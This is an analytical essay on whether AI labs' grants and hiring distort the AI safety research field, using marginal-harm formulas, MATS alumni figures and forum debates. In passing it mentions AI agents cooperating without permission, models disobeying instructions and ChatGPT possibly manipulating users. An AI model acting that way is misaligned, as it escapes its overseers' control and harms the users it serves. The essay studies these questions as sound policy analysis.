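Safety research that cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 30 percent leaves society $20 billion worse off, because it leads to the release of a model that would otherwise have been held back. Further research turns the loss into a gain. *When is AI safety research harmful* makes a similar argument, and adds that the problem is smaller if safety failures are gradual.

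If the company in this example had to pay for all the damage, or a regulator could block the release, it would wait until the chance of disaster was below 10 percent. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, outside audits and a way to withdraw a model after release. They expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall with such precautions.

### Could safety research help reckless labs win?

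*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a forum post from 2026, applies a similar worry to competition between labs. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious labs improve their AI more slowly than reckless labs.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to kill everyone.
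4. Without strong policy work, cautious labs adopt more outside safety standards than reckless labs do.

In the post's worst scenario, researchers keep finding that models need more safeguards, and only cautious labs add them. Reckless labs pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to improve the next ones. According to the post, a world with little safety research and little regulation would be better than this one, though plenty of both would be best. The post therefore recommends moving people, and if necessary money, from technical research to lobbying and advocacy.

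According to the post, the second premise is perhaps the weakest, and Anthropic's success is evidence against it. Anthropic's caution has lost it some business, since the US government designated it a supply-chain risk and federal contractors can't use its products. But its reputation for caution evidently didn't deter investors, who were eager to buy its shares when it went public. One could answer that Anthropic is less cautious than its reputation suggests, in which case its success is weak evidence about what happens to truly cautious labs.

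The post concedes that the leading labs have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, but says this probably won't last. This similarity also casts doubt on the first premise. OpenAI had a large lead when it released ChatGPT, but its competitors caught up.

The argument also conflicts with Ellen's. He worries that safety methods make products better, but if they do, cautious labs gain from using them and reckless labs have good reason to copy them. The 2026 argument applies to safeguards that take up a lab's time or money, such as long tests before release. A given method could do either kind of harm, but it's unlikely to do much of both.

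Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on how large the effects are. Let *q* be the chance that a reckless lab leads, and let *r* and *c* be the chances of catastrophe if the leader is reckless or cautious. The total risk is

*qr + (1 − q)c*.

If the reckless lab has a 50 percent chance of leading (*q*), and the risk is 30 percent if it leads (*r*) and 20 percent if it doesn't (*c*), the total risk is 25 percent. If safety research lowers *c* to 15 percent, the total rises only if the research also raises *q* above 67 percent. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for a few extra safety tests.

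This argument applies to outside research as much as to research at labs. It counts against lab influence mainly if labs draw people into technical work who would otherwise have worked on policy.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that investigated how dangerous AI might be. He thinks that companies like Anthropic are building technology that has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that none of them has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined anyway because he thought he might be able to help most there.

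He believes Anthropic does more good than harm. An AI company can share alignment research on the best models, demonstrate frightening model behaviour, set good examples for the industry and support regulation or a pause. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that this outweighs its part in the race. But he is wary of expecting it to do them when they would badly damage its business. He also warns that imagining the world without Anthropic can mislead, because its staff would be doing something else.

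Carlsmith's decision doesn't depend on this judgement. A typical employee of a harmful company helps it do harm, but a particular job there can still do good. He thinks some people he knows who work on safety at companies he likes less are right to stay. The distinction between total and marginal harm therefore applies to one person's career as well.

He also gives an argument against his own job, which is that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, so better instructions might not help much. He still thinks the work is worth trying, and expects to learn a lot about how labs operate even if he later leaves.

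His answer is weakest on the objection that matters most for the wider field, that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI. He agrees that it may, and that this could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company, but says he is "mostly just biting the bullet". He did negotiate the right to publish without approval on anything except his work at Anthropic, and he would treat losing his freedom to write as a strong reason to leave.

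Carlsmith also has money at stake. A commenter argued that somebody helping to evaluate Claude shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest, but planned to accept shares for now, partly so he could donate and partly for his own security and family. Another Anthropic employee replied that shares had very little effect on their own decisions, and that friends, colleagues and a stable, prestigious job were stronger sources of bias. If so, paying safety staff only in cash would leave most of the bias.

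### Resigning, refusing and staying

Jacob Coxon made the opposite choice. He had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and in September 2026 he resigned, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web, he thought their safety work was real but inadequate under so much pressure to compete. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the race would force it to cut corners.

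Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so resigning had a real financial cost. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as strongly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Hubinger kept his job, so he had more to lose by saying this than Coxon did.

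Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026). But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and attributed the difference to the message's reach and the political moment. The next person to resign may get far less attention.

A lab may find it easier to act on a resignation over a specific decision. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its advertising strategy and the danger that ChatGPT could manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI could change that strategy by itself, but it couldn't end the race that Coxon objected to.

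Kabir, a LessWrong writer, urged worried employees to refuse harmful work and let the lab fire them instead of resigning. *What the pro-democracy movement knows about quitting* tests this idea against research by Pinckney and Trilling on how people inside institutions respond when elected governments erode democracy. Refusing to cooperate succeeded 67 percent of the time and verbal protest 33 percent. When outside campaigners relied mainly on quiet outreach, the institution moved towards democracy about 39 percent of the time, while campaigns that relied on protest did worse than no campaign at all.

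The post, whose author helps run an election-defence project, warns that the sample is small and shows only correlation. An official who refuses to certify a false election result may also have more power than a researcher, because a lab can give the researcher's work to someone else. Oliver Habryka expected a lab to sideline the researcher and wait for a mistake that would justify dismissal. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers that October, it said they had mishandled sensitive information, and a lab that wanted to punish dissent could give the same reason.

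*PaulB's Quick takes* suggests that employees should secretly slow progress, for instance by being bad at their jobs. Such sabotage would undermine the case for having safety staff at labs. Managers who suspected safety staff of it would have good reason to keep them away from important decisions, and evaluators would have to wonder whether to believe them.

Employees can also speak out without resigning. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) urged lab researchers who consider the race unacceptable to say so openly, instead of saving their influence for small improvements. One person replied by publicly endorsing a global pause, while another doubted that pushing for a ban was the best plan. Hubinger's statement a year later shows that resigning and staying can complement each other. Coxon's departure prompted him to speak, and he could describe Anthropic's plans with the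 authority of someone still working on them.

### Which benefits need influence over the wider field

| Benefit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Research on the most capable models | Safety staff at labs, or access for outsiders |
| Faster use of safety methods in products | Safety staff who work with product teams |
| Objections from inside | Safety staff who can speak without losing their jobs |
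| Expensive experiments | Money or credits that leave researchers free to choose the question |
| Early warning of new problems | Outsiders who change their research in response to a lab's evidence |
| Outside research that labs can readily use | Outsiders who choose topics and methods with labs in mind |

Only two of these benefits require labs to influence what outsiders study: early warning, and research that labs can readily use. The others can still increase that influence as a side effect. When a lab hires someone like Carlsmith, the field loses an independent researcher, and students who want a similar job may choose topics that would impress the lab. Credits also make some projects cheaper than others. A lab can reduce these effects, for example by paying into a fund that somebody else runs, but it can't eliminate them.

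The best argument for wider lab influence is that labs can warn others about problems early. If a lab discovers that its agents cooperate without permission, outside researchers should probably study this sooner than they had planned. But they need the lab's evidence more than its advice. If the lab publishes transcripts and test results, and not only a list of priorities, they can decide whether the problem is important without having to trust its judgement.

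Some outsiders also have good reason to work on what labs can use, because a safeguard that no lab can afford to run protects nobody. But companies already have a strong incentive to develop methods that make their products more useful, so Guest and colleagues advise governments and foundations to favour work that reduces risk a great deal relative to how much it improves products. If outsiders follow the labs' preferences instead, they may do work that the labs would have paid for anyway and neglect work that no company has a reason to fund.

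## How to calculate the harm of a small increase in influence

An organisation deciding whether to accept help from a lab can't undo the influence labs already have. It can only add a little more or decline to. If *I* is the labs' influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and *H(I)* is the net harm it does, the marginal harm of a decision that raises influence by *d* is

*H(I + d) − H(I)*.

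The decision may also have benefits that don't come from the labs' influence, such as paying for people's training. If those are worth *B*, the decision is worthwhile when

*B > H(I + d) − H(I)*.

The change *d* is the difference between the influence labs will have if the organisation accepts and the influence they would have if it refused. It is easy to use a different baseline by mistake. In the comments on *What just happened?*, two people agreed that the AI safety community probably hadn't made alignment worse than it would have been if the community had never existed. But one of them thought the community might have done worse than if its members had followed an obvious alternative, such as staying out of the labs. Both comparisons are reasonable, but *d* is like the second, which is the only one that resembles a choice people had to make.

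### A lab's grant to a training programme

Suppose a lab offers a grant to a programme that trains safety researchers. If the programme accepts, twenty of its trainees will join labs. If it refuses, it will find money elsewhere, and twelve of those trainees will still join labs and the other eight will join independent organisations. So the grant moves eight people to labs, which in a field of 1,000 raises the labs' share of researchers by 0.8 percentage points. If we use this share as a proxy for influence, *d* is 0.008.

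Headcount is a crude stand-in because it ignores differences in talent and fame, as well as any effect on trainees who never join a lab. But it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

Let the harm at full influence be about 100 units. If full influence would raise the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points, for example, one unit would raise it by 0.05 points, or one chance in 2,000. The harm of the grant then depends on the labs' share beforehand and on the shape of *H*. The table gives the harm in units for three possible shapes, where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*:

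| Labs' share without the grant | Straight line: *H* = 100*I* | Square root: *H* = 100√*I* | Threshold: *H* = 100/(1 + exp(−20(*I* − 0.6))) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

When the training is worth 1 unit and the labs' share is 50 percent, the programme should accept the grant if the harm follows the straight line or the square root, and refuse it if the harm follows the threshold curve. At a 25 percent share, which is closer to the labs' actual share by headcount, it should accept in all three cases.

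A large total harm doesn't imply a large marginal harm. On the threshold curve, labs with 80 percent of the field do 98 units of harm in total, but the grant adds only 0.26. Labs with 50 percent do 12 units in total, but the grant adds 1.8, almost seven times as much. For a small *d*, the marginal harm is roughly *d* times the slope of the curve, and the curve is nearly flat at 80 percent because most of the damage has already happened. So a long list of harms that labs have done to the field isn't enough to show that one more grant would do much harm. The labs' existing influence may still be unacceptable even if the grant would add little harm.

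### What kind of field each curve describes

Harm grows in proportion to the number of researchers who move to labs if each move harms the field by the same amount. This would be roughly true if researchers worked on separate, equally important problems and nobody's choice of topic affected anyone else's. The harm from each move would then be the loss of the work that researcher would have done outside the lab.

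Under the square-root curve, the first few researchers to join labs add the most harm. With a quarter of the field's researchers, labs do half the harm they would do with all of them. This could happen if a few famous people at labs set research fashions for everyone else, so that later recruits add little harm. It could also happen if labs hired the most original outsiders first.

People disagree about whether one kind of harm, faster AI progress, has already levelled off like this. In a 2026 debate about capacity-building (recruiting and training people for the field), one participant argued that safety researchers used to speed up AI a lot because so few others took AGI seriously, and that another recruit should matter less now that much of the industry does. Someone else replied that people in the industry talk about AGI mostly because it has become socially acceptable, and that the people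 who work out what to build next are still those who think for themselves about advanced AI. If so, the right recruit could still speed up AI progress a great deal.

The threshold curve describes a field that can tolerate a lot of lab influence until it has too few independent people to check the labs' work. Suppose panels of three randomly chosen researchers review every important safety claim, and a panel with a lab majority won't publish anything that would hurt the labs. If labs employ a quarter of researchers, 16 percent of panels have a lab majority. If they employ half, 50 percent do, and if they employ three-quarters, 84 percent do. The harm rises fastest when labs employ about half of researchers. Larger panels would make the rise steeper, and if a panel could still do its job with a small lab majority, the steepest part would be at a higher share, as it is in the table.

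None of these curves allows for the possibility that some lab influence is good. For that we need one that falls before it rises, such as

*H* = 150*I*² − 50*I*.

This describes a field in which the first safety researchers at labs do a lot of good, for instance by getting safety methods into products, but each further move does less good and harms the outside field more. When labs have 25 percent of researchers, *H* is about −3, so their influence does more good than harm. But the grant does 0.2 units of harm, because *H* rises once labs have more than 17 percent. Someone who believes this can think the labs' influence has been good so far and still refuse the grant if the training is worth less than 0.2 units.

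Sam Marks's comments on *What just happened?* give some support to the idea that the benefits level off. He wrote that so many of Anthropic's capabilities staff already care about safety that another one would have little influence. He also expects all employees to lose influence as AI systems take over more of the research. But he thinks joining a safety team at a lab can be a good choice, so he would presumably draw different curves for different jobs.

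### Who would have done it anyway?

Twelve of the twenty trainees who join labs would have done so without the grant. If the programme's critics attribute all twenty to the grant, they get a *d* of 0.02 and overstate the harm by a factor of 2.5, assuming harm rises in a straight line with *d*.

The programme could also be replacing other people. Suppose the labs have a fixed number of vacancies and would have filled some of them with researchers who already work in the field. When a trainee takes one of these jobs, the person who would have had it stays outside. If a fraction *r* of the eight extra trainees replace someone in this way,

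*d = 0.008(1 − r)*.

If all eight do, the labs' share doesn't change. The grant could still do harm if the trainees are more useful to the labs than the people they replaced, but a headcount wouldn't measure that.

Replacement can also make a decision worse than it looks. Marks says a lab can often reassign people who aren't mainly motivated by safety to applied alignment, which improves current products. If a safety researcher joins the lab and takes over that work, her colleagues can go back to making models more capable, so the effect of hiring her may be to add a capabilities researcher. Marks still thinks safety researchers should do some applied work, because they learn how real training works and notice simple improvements that others miss.

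The programme has to treat benefits in the same way. Another commenter argued that companies already want to fix the problems they can easily see, so solving those problems sooner may add little, and that the years before then would be better spent on problems that are harder to understand and less useful to a business. A reply pointed out that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough for the world to wait for a solution, so earlier work on it could still be valuable.

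A third commenter complained of "a kind of accounting fraud" in which people take credit for the good effects of speeding up AI but assume the bad effects would have happened anyway. The training programme would make this mistake if it credited the grant with training all twenty recruits while pointing out that twelve would have joined labs anyway. If it could have trained most of them with other money, it shouldn't credit the grant with their training either.

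The grant might also enlarge the field. Suppose that labs would employ 500 of 1,000 researchers without the grant, and that it moves eight people to labs but also brings sixteen newcomers into independent organisations. Labs then employ 508 of 1,016 researchers, which is still half, and the number of independent researchers has also risen from 500 to 508. If harm depends on the labs' share, the grant has done none, but if it depends on how many people labs employ, the grant has done as much harm as it would have without the newcomers.

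### Why a better ratio doesn't prove less harm

One argument from the debate about capacity-building doesn't require estimating a harm curve. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a training programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The participant who made the argument considered this much better, and also thought it very pessimistic to assume that half of all trainees would go into capabilities. The figures for MATS alumni support the view that this assumption is pessimistic.

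The trouble is that almost any programme would pass this test. If there are *C* capabilities researchers and *S* safety researchers, adding *x* and *y* people to the two groups improves the ratio whenever

*x/y < C/S*.

So a programme that sent 4,500 people into capabilities and 500 into safety would improve the ratio too, from 10:1 to 9.7:1, even though it would make the capabilities workforce 45 percent larger.

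The ratio does measure something useful. Suppose building dangerous AI takes 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work, and that everyone is equally productive:

| | Ratio | Years until dangerous AI | Safety research done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10:1 | 10 | 10,000 researcher-years |
| 500 people join each group | 7:1 | 9.5 | 14,300 researcher-years |
| 4,500 join capabilities, 500 join safety | 9.7:1 | 6.9 | 10,300 researcher-years |

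The amount of safety research completed in time is 100,000 divided by the ratio. A better ratio therefore means more research, but the time available also matters, because governments need it to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. The programme in the bottom row produces 3 percent more safety research but leaves three years less time. Even the 500-and-500 programme shortens the time available by about six months, though it produces 43 percent more research, which could well be worth it.

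A better approach is to compare the effect of one more person in each group. If a safety recruit does *b* units of good and a capabilities recruit does *k* units of harm, adding 500 of each does good when *b* is greater than *k*, whatever the ratio between the groups was beforehand. Someone replying on behalf of MATS guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, and thought ten was also possible. At 100 to one, adding 500 to each group would be as good as adding 495 safety researchers and no capabilities researchers. At ten to one, it would be as good as adding 450. If either guess is roughly right, the programme is clearly worthwhile. But that conclusion rests on a guess, and nobody has measured how many capabilities researchers one safety researcher makes up for.

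Averages like these also obscure the effect of the people who matter most, because the ratio counts the founder of an AGI lab as one capabilities researcher out of 10,000. Another participant suggested that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as results of capacity-building, then capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good so far. Someone replied that this was plausible, but that anyone who counts the harms so broadly should count the benefits just as broadly, including having a community that worried about AI early and could help the world understand it.

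The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers has a more basic flaw as a way to judge lab influence. The grant in the earlier example moves eight safety researchers from independent organisations to labs. Because all eight are still safety researchers, the ratio stays the same however much harm the move does.

### Ngo's objection to marginal reasoning

Richard Ngo thinks people in the field are bad at estimating marginal effects and should rely on such estimates much less. One problem is that a person who wants a particular answer can usually find a version of the future that supports it.

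A small change in one guess can reverse the decision about the grant. The programme has to guess how many trainees would have joined labs without the grant. If it guesses 16 instead of 12, the number of people moved falls from eight to four. On the threshold curve, starting from 50 percent, the estimated harm falls from 1.8 units to 0.9. If the training is worth 1 unit, the programme can now accept the grant. Nobody can prove the guess wrong, because nobody will ever see the careers those trainees would have had without the grant. The person guessing may also have a motive to choose the higher number, such as needing the money to pay staff.

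The other problem is that people forget that others are reasoning the same way. *What just happened?* compares marginal arguments to timing a stock-market bubble. Ngo thinks you should be very sceptical of someone who says the market is in a bubble but promises to invest your money while prices rise and sell before prices fall. Whether the plan works depends on when everyone else sells, and many of them have the same plan. Everyone who buys also makes the bubble bigger.

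A programme would be making this kind of bet if it took lab money now and planned to stop once labs became too influential. Ngo is also sceptical of an argument by Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on AI risk, that a voluntary pause now might waste the world's willingness to pause AI, which will be more useful later. Shulman could be right, but someone who always expects a better time to pause will never do it.

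The comparison with a bubble has limits. Investors who sell too late find out when they lose money, but a training programme may never learn that it has misjudged its influence, which makes self-deception easier. A programme can also do good even if every other programme does the same, whereas an investor gains only by selling before others do.

Ngo's solution is to choose as if you were choosing for many more people than yourself. He gives six reasons:

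1. Your decision helps set the norms of the field.
2. Other people may copy it.
3. Underestimating your influence is worse than overestimating it, because your actions then matter more than you thought.
4. If you were right about the danger of AI, you may be right about other things too, so your work may matter more than most people's.
5. People who reason like you will make the same choice.
6. Many people have the moral intuition, associated with Kant, that you should act only in ways you could want everyone to act.

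The formula can account for norms and copying, because both are effects of the decision. If accepting the grant leads two similar programmes to accept one, *d* is 0.024 instead of 0.008. On the threshold curve, starting from 50 percent, the harm rises from 1.8 units to 6.0. The formula can also account for the third reason. If a programme thinks it equally likely that nobody will copy it or that nine others will, the average harm is 15 units, nearly all of it from the possibility that others follow. The programme should include that possibility in its estimate, but it doesn't need to deliberately exaggerate its influence.

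The fifth reason is different, because two programmes can reach the same decision without either affecting the other. Philosophers disagree about what to do in such cases. Under causal decision theory, you consider only what your choice causes, while under evidential decision theory you consider what it is evidence of, including what similar people will choose. But even under causal decision theory, you need to predict what the other programmes will do, because their decisions determine where on the curve the next grant falls.

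### Ten programmes that decide the same way

Suppose ten programmes of the same size each receive the same offer, and labs currently have 50 percent of the field. If all ten accept, 80 people move and *d* is 0.08:

| Curve | Harm if one programme accepts | Ten times that | Actual harm if all ten accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Square root | 0.56 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Threshold | 1.8 | 18 | 28 |

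On the straight line, a programme reaches the same conclusion whether it considers only itself or all ten programmes, because the harm and the benefits both grow tenfold. On the square-root curve, programmes that consider only themselves slightly overestimate the harm. Ngo's objection applies on the threshold curve, where each grant accepted makes the next more harmful, from 1.8 units of harm for the first to 3.8 for the tenth.

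Now suppose the training is worth 2.6 units to each programme. Each one assumes that the others will refuse, and correctly calculates that in that case accepting would do only 1.8 units of harm. All ten therefore accept, and together they produce 26 units of benefit and 28 units of harm.

If each programme instead assumes that the other nine will accept, it expects that accepting would do 3.8 units of harm, so it refuses. All ten then refuse, even though any one of them could have accepted and done only 1.8 units of harm. Unless they talk to each other, they face the same difficulty as investors in a bubble, because the right choice depends on what the others do and the others are making the same calculation.

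This may have happened with ChatGPT. Ngo expects that the team justified the launch by thinking that somebody else would release a similar product if they didn't. But the others who might have done so were largely people who also cared about alignment, and they may have been thinking the same thing.

Marks accepted part of Ngo's argument. He said he was following much the same policy as Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, and would have made many of the same choices as Christiano. If those choices had made things worse, he would change his own policy rather than argue that this time was different. This is a sensible way to correct for bias, because it relies on the record of several people who reasoned alike instead of a forecast about one person. But Marks wasn't convinced that their work had done more harm than good, and Ngo replied that he doubted anyone could reliably compare the two. Ngo's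 case therefore depends less on how much harm marginal reasoning has done than on how often he thinks people have fooled themselves with it.

### The defence of marginal reasoning

The ten programmes went wrong because they didn't know what the others were doing. Suppose they decide one after another and announce their decisions. The first four grants do 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5 units of harm, so those programmes accept. The fifth would do 2.7 units, more than the training is worth, so the fifth programme refuses and so do the rest. The results differ a lot:

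| How the programmes decide | Number that accept | Benefit | Harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each assumes the others will refuse | 10 | 26 | 28.2 | −2.2 |
| All follow one rule, either accept or refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each knows what earlier programmes did | 4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | +1.9 |

Choosing for everyone avoids the bad result but gives up the best one. The programmes could get the best result with a more flexible rule, such as "accept only if fewer than four others have". That rule came from calculating marginal harm, and it is compatible with Ngo's advice because everyone could follow it. Ngo calls his principle blunt, especially for people in unusual situations, though he would rather they applied it too much than too little.

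It's also unclear which choice the principle supports. Ngo thinks people who followed it would be less likely to join unethical organisations in the hope of limiting the damage. But one commenter in effect used it to argue against quitting, because if everyone who fears AI left the labs, only people who don't fear it would build it. To decide between these conclusions, we would still have to estimate how labs would behave with and without these people.

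The fear of self-deception can also be a reason to use marginal reasoning. A commenter argued that people who worry about rationalising should prefer standard methods, such as ordinary economics, because others can check their work. Critics have much more to check when someone writes down *d*, *B* and a harm curve than when someone says only that accepting the grant would be a betrayal, or that the programme can be trusted. The numbers may still be biased, but critics can more easily find out where.

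Ngo wants the community to assume that people who appeal to very hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals are rationalising, unless they have shown a lot of integrity. A commenter objected that such a strict norm would require too much conformity and rule out too many good strategies. The commenter preferred that people honestly try to estimate the effects of their choices, even though some would fool themselves. Ngo's norm would also require people to judge who has integrity, and they may fool themselves about their friends' integrity as easily as about their own jobs.

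A training programme could take Ngo's worry seriously and still do the calculation. Before accepting the grant, it could publish its estimate that twelve of the twenty trainees would join labs anyway, explain how it got that number, and say what result would make it refuse the next grant. If it had more good applicants than places, it could also choose among them by lottery and compare the careers of those it accepted and rejected. This comparison would measure the effect of the programme, not of the lab's money, but it would make a convenient answer harder to invent.

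Marginal reasoning is weakest when one decision can achieve little but many together could achieve a lot. Suppose labs have 80 percent of the field and harm follows the threshold curve. A programme that keeps eight people out of the labs by giving up a lab grant prevents only 0.3 units of harm. If the grant pays for training that produces 1 unit of benefit, giving it up looks like a mistake. But if thirty programmes gave up such grants together, the labs' share would fall to 56 percent. The programmes would lose 30 units of benefit and prevent 67 units of harm.

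*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to a retrospective by Ngo, proposes handling decisions like this with pledges that take effect only when enough people have signed. Each of the thirty programmes could promise to refuse lab money once the other twenty-nine had promised too, so none would risk giving up its grant with almost no effect.

The post is about lab employees, and it warns that such pledges work only if enough people might sign. If safety-minded staff could win a dispute inside a lab with 50 percent of the employees but have only 5 percent, it recommends first recruiting more people who share their values. Ngo's advice to choose for a wider group has the same limit. If only three of the thirty programmes share a programme's concerns and it chooses as if for all thirty, it would give up its grant for a result that three programmes can't achieve.

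## Why the harm is hard to estimate, and how to decide anyway

The earlier calculations used invented numbers. A real programme considering a lab's grant would have to find out how many people the grant would move to labs, what they would have done otherwise, and how much the move would matter. Better record-keeping would solve only part of this problem.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Influence has no agreed unit. Even counting the people who leave a programme for capabilities work is hard. An erratum in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* gives the figure for early MATS alumni as 7, 4.1 or about 1 percent, depending on whether it includes people who finished the programme or answered the survey too late. Alumni on safety teams at the labs mostly described their work as alignment or control, so a critic who counts those teams as capabilities research would get a higher figure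 from the same answers. We also can't tell from a headcount whether a lab gains more influence by hiring ten graduates or by publishing a paper that a hundred people imitate.

Labs also attract people who already agree with them. Suppose 80 percent of a lab's safety staff think current training methods can align powerful AI, compared with 50 percent of outside researchers. If 75 percent of the staff already thought so when they applied, working at the lab changed the figure by only 5 points. The other 25 points come from who applied and whom the lab hired, and a survey of current staff can't separate that from the effect of working there.

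Training programmes have the same difficulty. In a survey of MATS alumni, 78 percent of respondents said that one of their publications possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. But 30 percent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found their own way into the field. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 mentioned research skills and 30 a stronger CV. Better skills help the field, but a stronger CV may only decide which of two good applicants gets a job.

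Selection can make harm look smaller too. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) answered critics of MATS's growth partly by arguing that most participants would have ended up working in AI anyway. The typical participant was a graduate student in a technical subject, and only 10 percent were undergraduates. This fairly answers the charge that MATS creates capabilities researchers. But most participants came from AI safety and effective altruism groups, so many may have been heading for safety work anyway. If so, MATS deserves less credit for its successes as well.

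To say that labs distort the research portfolio, someone has to know what a better one would look like. Kidd once tried to calculate just how large the field should be. He supposed that aligning advanced AI would take as much work as the Apollo programme, which he put at 90,000 engineers and scientists for nine years. He also supposed that AI tools would make each researcher 30 times as productive, and that about three years would be available. That comes to

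*(90,000 × 9) / (30 × 3) = 9,000 people*.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that combining these numbers was a stretch. Another commenter pointed out that extra people can't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Even if the figure of 9,000 were right, we still wouldn't know how many of those people should study interpretability.

Asking employers doesn't settle the question. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* reports that small organisations wanted people who could develop existing lines of research, growing ones also wanted managers and good communicators, and universities also valued people who could connect theory with experiments. These answers describe whom employers want to hire, and if labs have already shaped what those employers do, a portfolio built on the answers will include the labs' influence. Researchers disagree as well. One MATS mentor thought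 that most of the projects in a recent cohort's poster display were shallow, but a mentor who values quick experiments might have been delighted by the same posters.

The same research can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on what else happens. One forum commenter suggested comparing the share of the remaining alignment problem that a result solves with the share of the remaining capabilities problem that it solves. Suppose that, at the current pace, alignment needs another 20 years and dangerous AI is 10 years away. A paper then solves 2 percent of what remains of alignment and 3 percent of what remains of capabilities:

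| | Before the paper | After the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Years of alignment work left | 20 | 19.6 |
| Years until dangerous AI | 10 | 9.7 |
| Missing years | 10 | 9.9 |
| How much faster alignment work must go to finish in time | 2.00 times | 2.02 times |

The paper fails the commenter's test, which is the right verdict if nobody will pause AI development and the only hope is to do alignment research faster. But if governments might pause development until alignment catches up, the paper helps slightly, because the pause can be shorter. Two people who agree on every number in the table could therefore still disagree about whether to publish, because they disagree about how likely a pause is.

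*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a similar result with a formal model in which companies divide resources between speed and safety. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can either raise or lower the chance that AGI leads to disaster once it arrives.

Finally, most people who know enough to judge the harm have a stake in the answer. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* is by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds recruitment and training, including MATS. It describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% of whom listed something the team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. The post warns that the team found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of work, and that people may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient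 Giving was asking. It also acknowledges that such work can do harm, such as by empowering people who make the field worse, but doesn't estimate how much. The four people it quotes in support all work at Coefficient Giving or at Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds.

Neutral judges are hard to find. In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited 17 training programmes and called for independent studies of their effects. Kidd replied that he would welcome a good study, but that judging safety research takes scarce expertise and that MATS would have a conflict of interest if it paid for the study. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times and never published the results. Publishing them would at least let outsiders check the reasoning of people who know the field.

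### How many capabilities researchers does one safety researcher offset?

The debate over MATS shows how far apart informed guesses can be. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd estimated that one additional typical MATS participant working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, because he thought most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and safety research had more easy discoveries left to make.

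The guess of about 100 in the 2026 debate about capacity-building was probably Kidd revising his own estimate, because the writer mentions "our alumni" and uses the words "now think". In another discussion, someone suggested as a first guess that recruitment should at least not worsen the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers, which they put at around 20 to 1.

The comment doesn't explain why the figure rose so much, and the reasons given in 2023 suggest it should have fallen. Labs now put enormous effort into general systems, so fewer capabilities researchers are doing work that doesn't matter. The safety field has grown, so it probably has fewer easy discoveries left. The best explanation, raised in the same debate, is that one more recruit matters less now that the industry takes AGI seriously.

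Kidd also became less worried that rapid growth would lower the quality of the field. In 2023 he called such concerns real and important, but in *AI safety undervalues founders* he wrote that he didn't really understand the concern about quality. Both changes in his views favour a larger MATS. He may have learned from watching it grow, but running the programme may also have led him to accept less evidence than he otherwise would have.

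For some decisions, the gap between 5 and 100 hardly matters. By MATS's count, eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. Say that a capabilities researcher does 1 unit of harm and a safety researcher does *m* units of good. Critics may object that some safety researchers do harm. One commenter argued that alignment work which succeeds only on current systems may speed up AI without helping to align the much more powerful systems that follow. If a fraction *f* of the safety alumni do as much harm as capabilities researchers, the net good from these nine people is

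*8m(1 − f) − 8f − 1*.

When *m* is 5, this is positive as long as *f* is below 81 percent. When *m* is 100, *f* can be almost 99 percent. So to conclude that MATS does harm, a critic has to think either that most safety research backfires or that even useful safety researchers do much less good than Kidd believes.

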